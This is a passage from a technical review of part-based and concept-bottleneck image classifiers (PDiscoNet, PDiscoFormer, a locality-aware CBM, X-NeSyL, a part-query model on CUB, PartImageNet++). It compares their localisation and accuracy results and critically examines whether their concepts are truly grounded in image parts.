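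| Dataset | Number of parts | Agreement with labelled parts | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 4 | 15.3 | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| CUB | 8 | 27.0 | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| CUB | 16 | 38.1 | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| PartImageNet | 8 | 8.8 | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| PartImageNet | 25 | 10.7 | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| PartImageNet | 50 | 14.2 | 86.1% | 90.8% |

Van der Klis and colleagues claim that their method, PDiscoNet, doesn't reduce accuracy. This holds for birds but not for PartImageNet, a more varied dataset of animals, cars and other objects, where accuracy was 1.8 to 4.7 points below the ordinary network's. On birds, the method also needed no extra annotation, though an agreement of 38.1 is still far from a match with the parts people recognise. On PartImageNet with 50 parts, its agreement was lower than the 16.5 for DINO, a transformer trained without any labels, although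 PDiscoNet scored higher on another measure of agreement.

The assumption of compactness also suits long or paired parts less well. A block of 3 by 4 cells has a total spread of 1.9, while a strip of 12 cells, which might be a tail, has the same area but a spread of 11.9. One wheel of 3 by 3 cells has a spread of 1.3, but two such wheels with centres 10 cells apart have a spread of 26.3 if they count as one part. The penalty therefore favours covering just one wheel, or treating the two wheels as different parts.

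According to Ramachandram, a successor called PDiscoFormer relaxes this assumption with a total-variation term. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring cells:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A) = \sum_{i,j} |A_{i+1,j} - A_{ij}| + |A_{i,j+1} - A_{ij}|$$

For a region where the map is 1, surrounded by zeros, this term equals the length of the region's outline. It is 14 for the block and 26 for the strip, so the strip is now at a much smaller disadvantage. The two wheels score 24, twice the score of one wheel, however far apart they are. The term still discourages speckle, but it allows a part to be long or in several pieces.

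PDiscoFormer reported the best part discovery results on CUB at the time among methods that don't use part labels. It also replaces PDiscoNet's ResNet with a DINO transformer, so the new term may not explain all of the improvement.

### Getting the locations from a vision-language model

Geometry can separate parts but can't identify which one is the wing. Jeon, Lee and colleagues supply this knowledge in their *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* through CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. They chose twelve bird parts by hand and used a language model to generate colours, shapes and patterns for each, giving concepts such as "black beak".

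CLIP then compares every patch of the picture with every concept, and the program shortlists the seven concepts that best fit each patch. Each concept has a prototype, and the prototypes of the shortlisted concepts must together predict the class, which encourages them to match features that recur across pictures. The program keeps the three closest prototypes for each patch, which gives a rough map $M_k$ of where concept $k$ should be.

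The model itself scores a concept from the average of the features $F_{hw}$ over the grid, with weights $w_k$. Training compares $M_k$ with a map of each cell's contribution:

$$V_k(h,w) = \frac{F_{hw} \cdot w_k}{HW}, \qquad L_{\text{local}} = \sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V_k \,\Vert\, M_k\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two maps are after a softmax. $V_k$ is Grad-CAM without the step that removes negative values. The score is a weighted sum of averaged features, so the cells' contributions add up to the score, apart from a constant. This means $V_k$ can't highlight cells that the classifier doesn't use, as Grad-CAM sometimes does, but a cell's features can still contain information from elsewhere in the picture.

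The table compares this model with two others that get their concepts from language models. One of them, VLG-CBM, also uses boxes from an automatic detector to avoid reporting absent concepts. The hit rate is how often the attributed region contains an annotated point on the part.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | IoU | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | LfCBM | 73.2% | 65.3% | 28.3% | 37.6% |
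| CUB | VLG-CBM | 76.5% | 53.8% | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| CUB | Locality-aware | 75.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% | 51.2% |
| Stanford Cars | LfCBM | 70.2% | 38.3% | 18.2% | 26.8% |
| Stanford Cars | VLG-CBM | 81.3% | 20.9% | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| Stanford Cars | Locality-aware | 79.3% | 71.6% | 30.4% | 53.2% |

On cars, every measure of localisation improved greatly. On birds, recall was 13.6 points higher than LfCBM's, but IoU was only 1.4 points higher, which suggests that the regions mostly got larger. If a single concept had these average scores, its region would have grown from about 0.7 to 1.2 times the area of the part's box. A larger region is also more likely to contain the annotated point.

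These scores come from Grad-CAM, which is almost the same map that the training adjusted, so a test that changes the picture is more informative. When Jeon and colleagues blacked out the box around the part in the bird images, the locality-aware model's concept scores kept 79% of their value, compared with 87–90% for the other two models. The improvement is real but modest, because most of the score remains without the part, and the blacked-out area itself may cause some of the drop.

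Training needs no human part annotations, but the maps can only be as good as CLIP is at assessing small crops. Reducing the patch size from 56 to 32 pixels lowered recall on birds from 51.2% to 44.1%, presumably because a small square of plumage could come from almost anywhere on the bird. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP was not built to identify such details.

### Rules that link parts to classes

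An expert may know which parts are typical of a class as well as what those parts look like. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021), in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, used this kind of knowledge to classify the façades of historic buildings. Their dataset, MonuMAI, has 1,092 photographs of buildings in four styles. Art experts labelled 4,583 boxes in these photographs, each as one of 14 elements. A knowledge graph links the elements to the styles. Its entry $G_{k,j}$ is $+1$ if element $j$ is typical of style $k$ and $-1$ otherwise. For example, the entry for the horseshoe arch and Hispanic-Muslim architecture is $+1$.

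A detector finds the elements and adds up its confidence for each kind. A small network then predicts the style from these 14 totals. To see how each element affected the prediction, the program computes Shapley values $S_{k,j}$, which average an element's effect over the orders in which the elements could be added. The disagreement with the graph is

$$\beta = \max(0,\, -G_{k,j}\, S_{k,j})$$

Suppose the detector finds a porthole on a Gothic façade, and the porthole raises the Gothic score by 0.3. Portholes aren't typical of Gothic buildings, so $G$ is $-1$ and $\beta$ is 0.3. The program multiplies the detector's loss for that box by $1 + \beta = 1.3$ or, in another version, by $e^{\beta} = 1.35$. It can also apply the largest weight in a picture to every box in that picture.

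This teaches the rule indirectly. The extra weight increases the detector's loss for errors on the porthole's box, but adds no penalty to the style classifier, which treated the porthole as a Gothic feature. If the detector was right about the porthole, there may be little to correct. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention penalising the style classifier as a possibility but did not try it.

They measured disagreement, roughly, by counting the links between elements and classes that conflict with the graph for each picture. They repeated the experiment on PASCAL-Part, where the classes are objects such as birds and buses.

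| Weighting of the detector's loss | MonuMAI, accuracy | MonuMAI, disagreement | PASCAL-Part, accuracy | PASCAL-Part, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 0.93 | 82.4% | 0.45 |
| Linear, per box | 86.3% | 0.69 | 79.7% | 0.65 |
| Exponential, per box | 88.6% | 1.16 | 81.0% | 0.55 |
| Linear, per picture | 87.2% | 0.55 | 80.3% | 0.42 |
| Exponential, per picture | 88.6% | 1.09 | 82.7% | 0.56 |

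Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues recommend the linear weighting per picture, which did best on both datasets. But two of the four weightings increased disagreement on MonuMAI, and three increased it on PASCAL-Part. Every weighting also made the detector less accurate at locating parts on PASCAL-Part, where its mean average precision fell from 36.5 to between 32.0 and 34.0. On MonuMAI it was between 41.9 and 44.2, compared with 42.5 without weighting.

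Classifying by parts helped on MonuMAI's façades, where an ordinary ResNet-101 reached 84.9%, and hurt on PASCAL-Part, where the ResNet-101 reached 87.2%. The part lists explain much of this difference. PASCAL-Part lists the same seven parts for cars and buses, so no rule about which parts are present can tell them apart. Even on MonuMAI, using the graph alone to choose a style from the detected elements was only 54.8% accurate. Renaissance and Baroque share rounded arches, portholes and lintelled doorways, which make up 43% of labelled elements.

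Writing the graph takes little work, since MonuMAI's has only 56 entries, but training the detector requires thousands of bounding boxes. The disagreement score also uses only the names of the elements, so it can't show whether the detector recognised a horseshoe arch from the arch itself or from the tiles around it.

### Giving each part its own query

Ramachandram's model for the CUB birds ties every concept to a part in advance and uses keypoints to show where the parts are. It starts from DINOv3 and leaves it unchanged. DINOv3 turns the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 patch features. The model adds twelve part queries, which are learned vectors assigned to parts such as the beak, wing and tail. Each query $q_p$ scores every patch $n$:

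$$S_{p,n} = \frac{q_p \cdot k_n}{\sqrt{d}} + \log(g_n + \varepsilon) - \frac{\lVert \phi_n - \mu_p \rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}$$

The first term measures how well the query matches $k_n$, a vector of $d$ numbers computed from the patch's features. The second uses $g_n$, an estimate between 0 and 1 of whether the patch is on the bird, so a patch showing a branch gets a large negative score. The $\varepsilon$ only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The third term is a Gaussian prior, which lowers the score as the patch's position $\phi_n$ gets further from the part's expected position $\mu_p$. Training starts with $\mu_p$ at the average of the part's keypoints and adjusts it together with the width $\sigma_p$.

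A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The model then combines the patches into one vector for the part, the part token $T_p$, and also computes the centre of the attention, $m_p$:

$$A_{p,n} = \frac{e^{S_{p,n}}}{\sum_r e^{S_{p,r}}}, \qquad T_p = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_n A_{p,n}\, v_n\Big), \qquad m_p = \sum_n A_{p,n}\, \phi_n$$

Here $v_n$ is another vector computed from the patch's features, and $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales the sum. A fixed table then assigns 293 of CUB's 312 attributes to one part each. For example, all 39 wing attributes use only the wing token. The remaining 19 of the 312 attributes describe size and overall shape, so they use a separate token that can use information from the whole bird. A linear classifier predicts the species from only the 312 attribute probabilities.

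Routing alone does not make the wing query attend to the wing, so an alignment loss penalises the distance between $m_p$ and the part's keypoint in pictures that have keypoints. Ramachandram varied how many pictures had them. In the table, a hit means the patch with the most attention is within one patch of the right keypoint. The figures with alignment are averages over three training runs.

| Pictures with keypoints | Share of the training set | Pointing accuracy | Species accuracy |
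|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 0.5% | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 1% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 269 | 5% | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 539 | 10% | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 1,348 | 25% | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| 2,697 | 50% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 100% | 70.4% | 88.9% |

The first 27 pictures add 44.8 points, and the remaining 5,367 add only 17.6. Twenty-seven pictures can't cover all 200 species, so the queries must learn something about parts that carries over between species. DINOv3's features and the fairly standard poses of CUB's birds probably help. Ramachandram expects the method to work best for single objects in such poses.

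A random patch anywhere in the picture would be a hit less than 1% of the time. If the bird covers 150 patches, a random patch on the bird would be a hit about 6% of the time, so 8.0% is roughly the rate to expect from queries that find the bird but not the part.

Ramachandram's abstract states that species accuracy stays within one point of the fully supervised model with or without keypoints. But the table shows a difference of 2.5 points without keypoints, and less than half a point with 27 or more pictures. Good localisation came with slightly better accuracy here, unlike in most experiments that guided maps towards whole objects.

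A weakness of the alignment loss is that it adjusts the centre of the attention, not its peak. Attention split evenly between the head and the tail, for example, has its centre on the body. In a version trained with boxes and all the keypoints but without the Gaussian prior, the centre was on average only 1.07 patches from the keypoint, yet pointing accuracy was 36.4%. Adding the prior raised accuracy to 52.2%. Replacing the boxes with a foreground estimate from DINOv3's own features, which follows the bird more closely, raised it to 70.4%.

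Ramachandram also tried replacing the keypoints with groups of similar patches found by a program. This reached 21.4% at best, partly because some groups corresponded to branches or fences.

### Does routing ensure grounding?

Ramachandram calls the grounding of concepts a structural guarantee, since a wing-colour score can't use the beak token however the model is trained. The guarantee applies only to tokens, and "wing token" is a label for whatever the wing query attends to, which may not be the wing. The run that reached 8.0% already had this routing. In an example from that run, the beak and eye queries were close to their parts, but the wing query covered most of the body, and the tail and belly queries drifted towards the head.

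He argues that any query could cover any part with the same concept loss, so training doesn't push one to the beak and another to the tail. With fixed routing, this can't be strictly true. If only the beak's patches revealed the beak's colour, a beak query covering the tail would make more mistakes, and training would move it. For the argument to hold even approximately, other patches must predict the beak's attributes nearly as well. This is probably because the colours of a bird's parts are correlated and patch features contain information from the whole bird. Identical labels within a species can't be the reason, since this model learned from instance-level labels.

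The second possibility matters even when the attention is in the right place. DINOv3 processes the whole picture before the queries select any patches. Suppose the features at the wing consist of two numbers, $w$ for the wing's own colour and $h$ for the colour of the head, which attention inside DINOv3 has copied there. All of the wing query's attention is on the wing, so the token is

$$T_{\text{wing}} = (w, h)$$

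If training gives the "red wing" score the weights $(0,1)$, the score equals $h$. The routing is intact and the pointing accuracy is perfect, but painting the wing blue would not change the score as long as $h$ stayed the same.

Aniraj and colleagues' results for DINOv3 with late masking suggest that this concern is realistic. They did not test Ramachandram's model, whose learned weights might favour local information, but the routing does not require them to do so.

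Ramachandram compares joint training with sequential training, which freezes the concept scores before the classifier learns from them. The comparison shows that concept scores can contain extra information even when attention is well placed.

| Training | Species accuracy | Pointing accuracy | Information about the species in the concept scores | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 89.0% | 70.8% | 0.660 | 0.221 |
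| Sequential | 77.1% | 64.2% | 0.321 | 0.020 |

The jointly trained model had better pointing accuracy, but its scores contained about twice as much information about the species, and its concept probabilities were much less reliable. Randomly corrupting half of the concepts eliminated nearly all of the sequential model's accuracy but barely affected the joint model's. The joint model's exact scores evidently contain information that a yes-or-no attribute does not. Ramachandram recommends sequential training when the concept values have to be trustworthy, even though it is less accurate.

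His reading of the model's mistakes also depends on what the tokens contain. For a Tennessee warbler, the attention was on the back, nape and beak, but the model confidently gave each the wrong colour. Because the attention was correct, he attributes the mistakes to the part of the model that judges colour. But information from another part of the bird, if those tokens contained it, could have caused the same mistakes.

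Routing makes the model's last step predictable. If a user corrects the predicted wing attributes, the species scores change by amounts that anyone can read from the classifier's weights. To find out whether those attributes depend on the wing, one would still have to change the wing in the picture or keep the parts separate inside the transformer, as Aniraj and colleagues' two-stage model does.

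### Training recognition on part masks

Masks give the most detailed information and cost the most. For PartImageNet++, 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours, or roughly five minutes for each newly annotated picture. Li and colleagues used the masks to train a ResNet-50 to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They attached small extra layers at three depths of the network, where the grids have 28, 14 and 7 cells on each side, and trained these layers to predict the part masks:

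$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{parts}}$$

The extra layers are removed after training, so the final network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. The hand-drawn masks cover only 100,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training pictures. A segmentation network trained on those masks produced the rest.

Li and colleagues wanted a network that is harder to fool. They used adversarial training throughout and measured accuracy after attacks that change each colour value by at most 4 of its 255 levels, or at most 8 in the stronger version.

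| Part masks in training | Unaltered pictures | Attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Hand-drawn only | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| Hand-drawn and automatic, deepest grid only | 67.3% | 36.9% | 8.8% |
| Hand-drawn and automatic, three grids | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

With both kinds of mask and all three grids, accuracy improved by about one point in each column. Average accuracy over four kinds of attack rose from 19.3% to 20.8%. Adding part knowledge did not always help. Training with only the hand-drawn masks made the network worse, perhaps because it overfitted to the annotated pictures, and supervising only the deepest grid reduced accuracy under attack.

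An improvement of this size is little evidence of which parts the network uses. Once the extra layers are removed, the class score doesn't have to depend on the part information they encouraged, and resistance to attacks doesn't show which regions of the image the network relies on.

Li and colleagues also compared the networks' mistakes on distorted pictures with people's. Their measure, error consistency, is 0 when a network and people make the same mistakes only as often as chance would predict. It rose from 0.195 to 0.204 with part masks and to 0.252 with adversarial training, which needs no masks. With both, it was 0.261. Part masks made the network's mistakes slightly more like people's, but adversarial training had about six times the effect.
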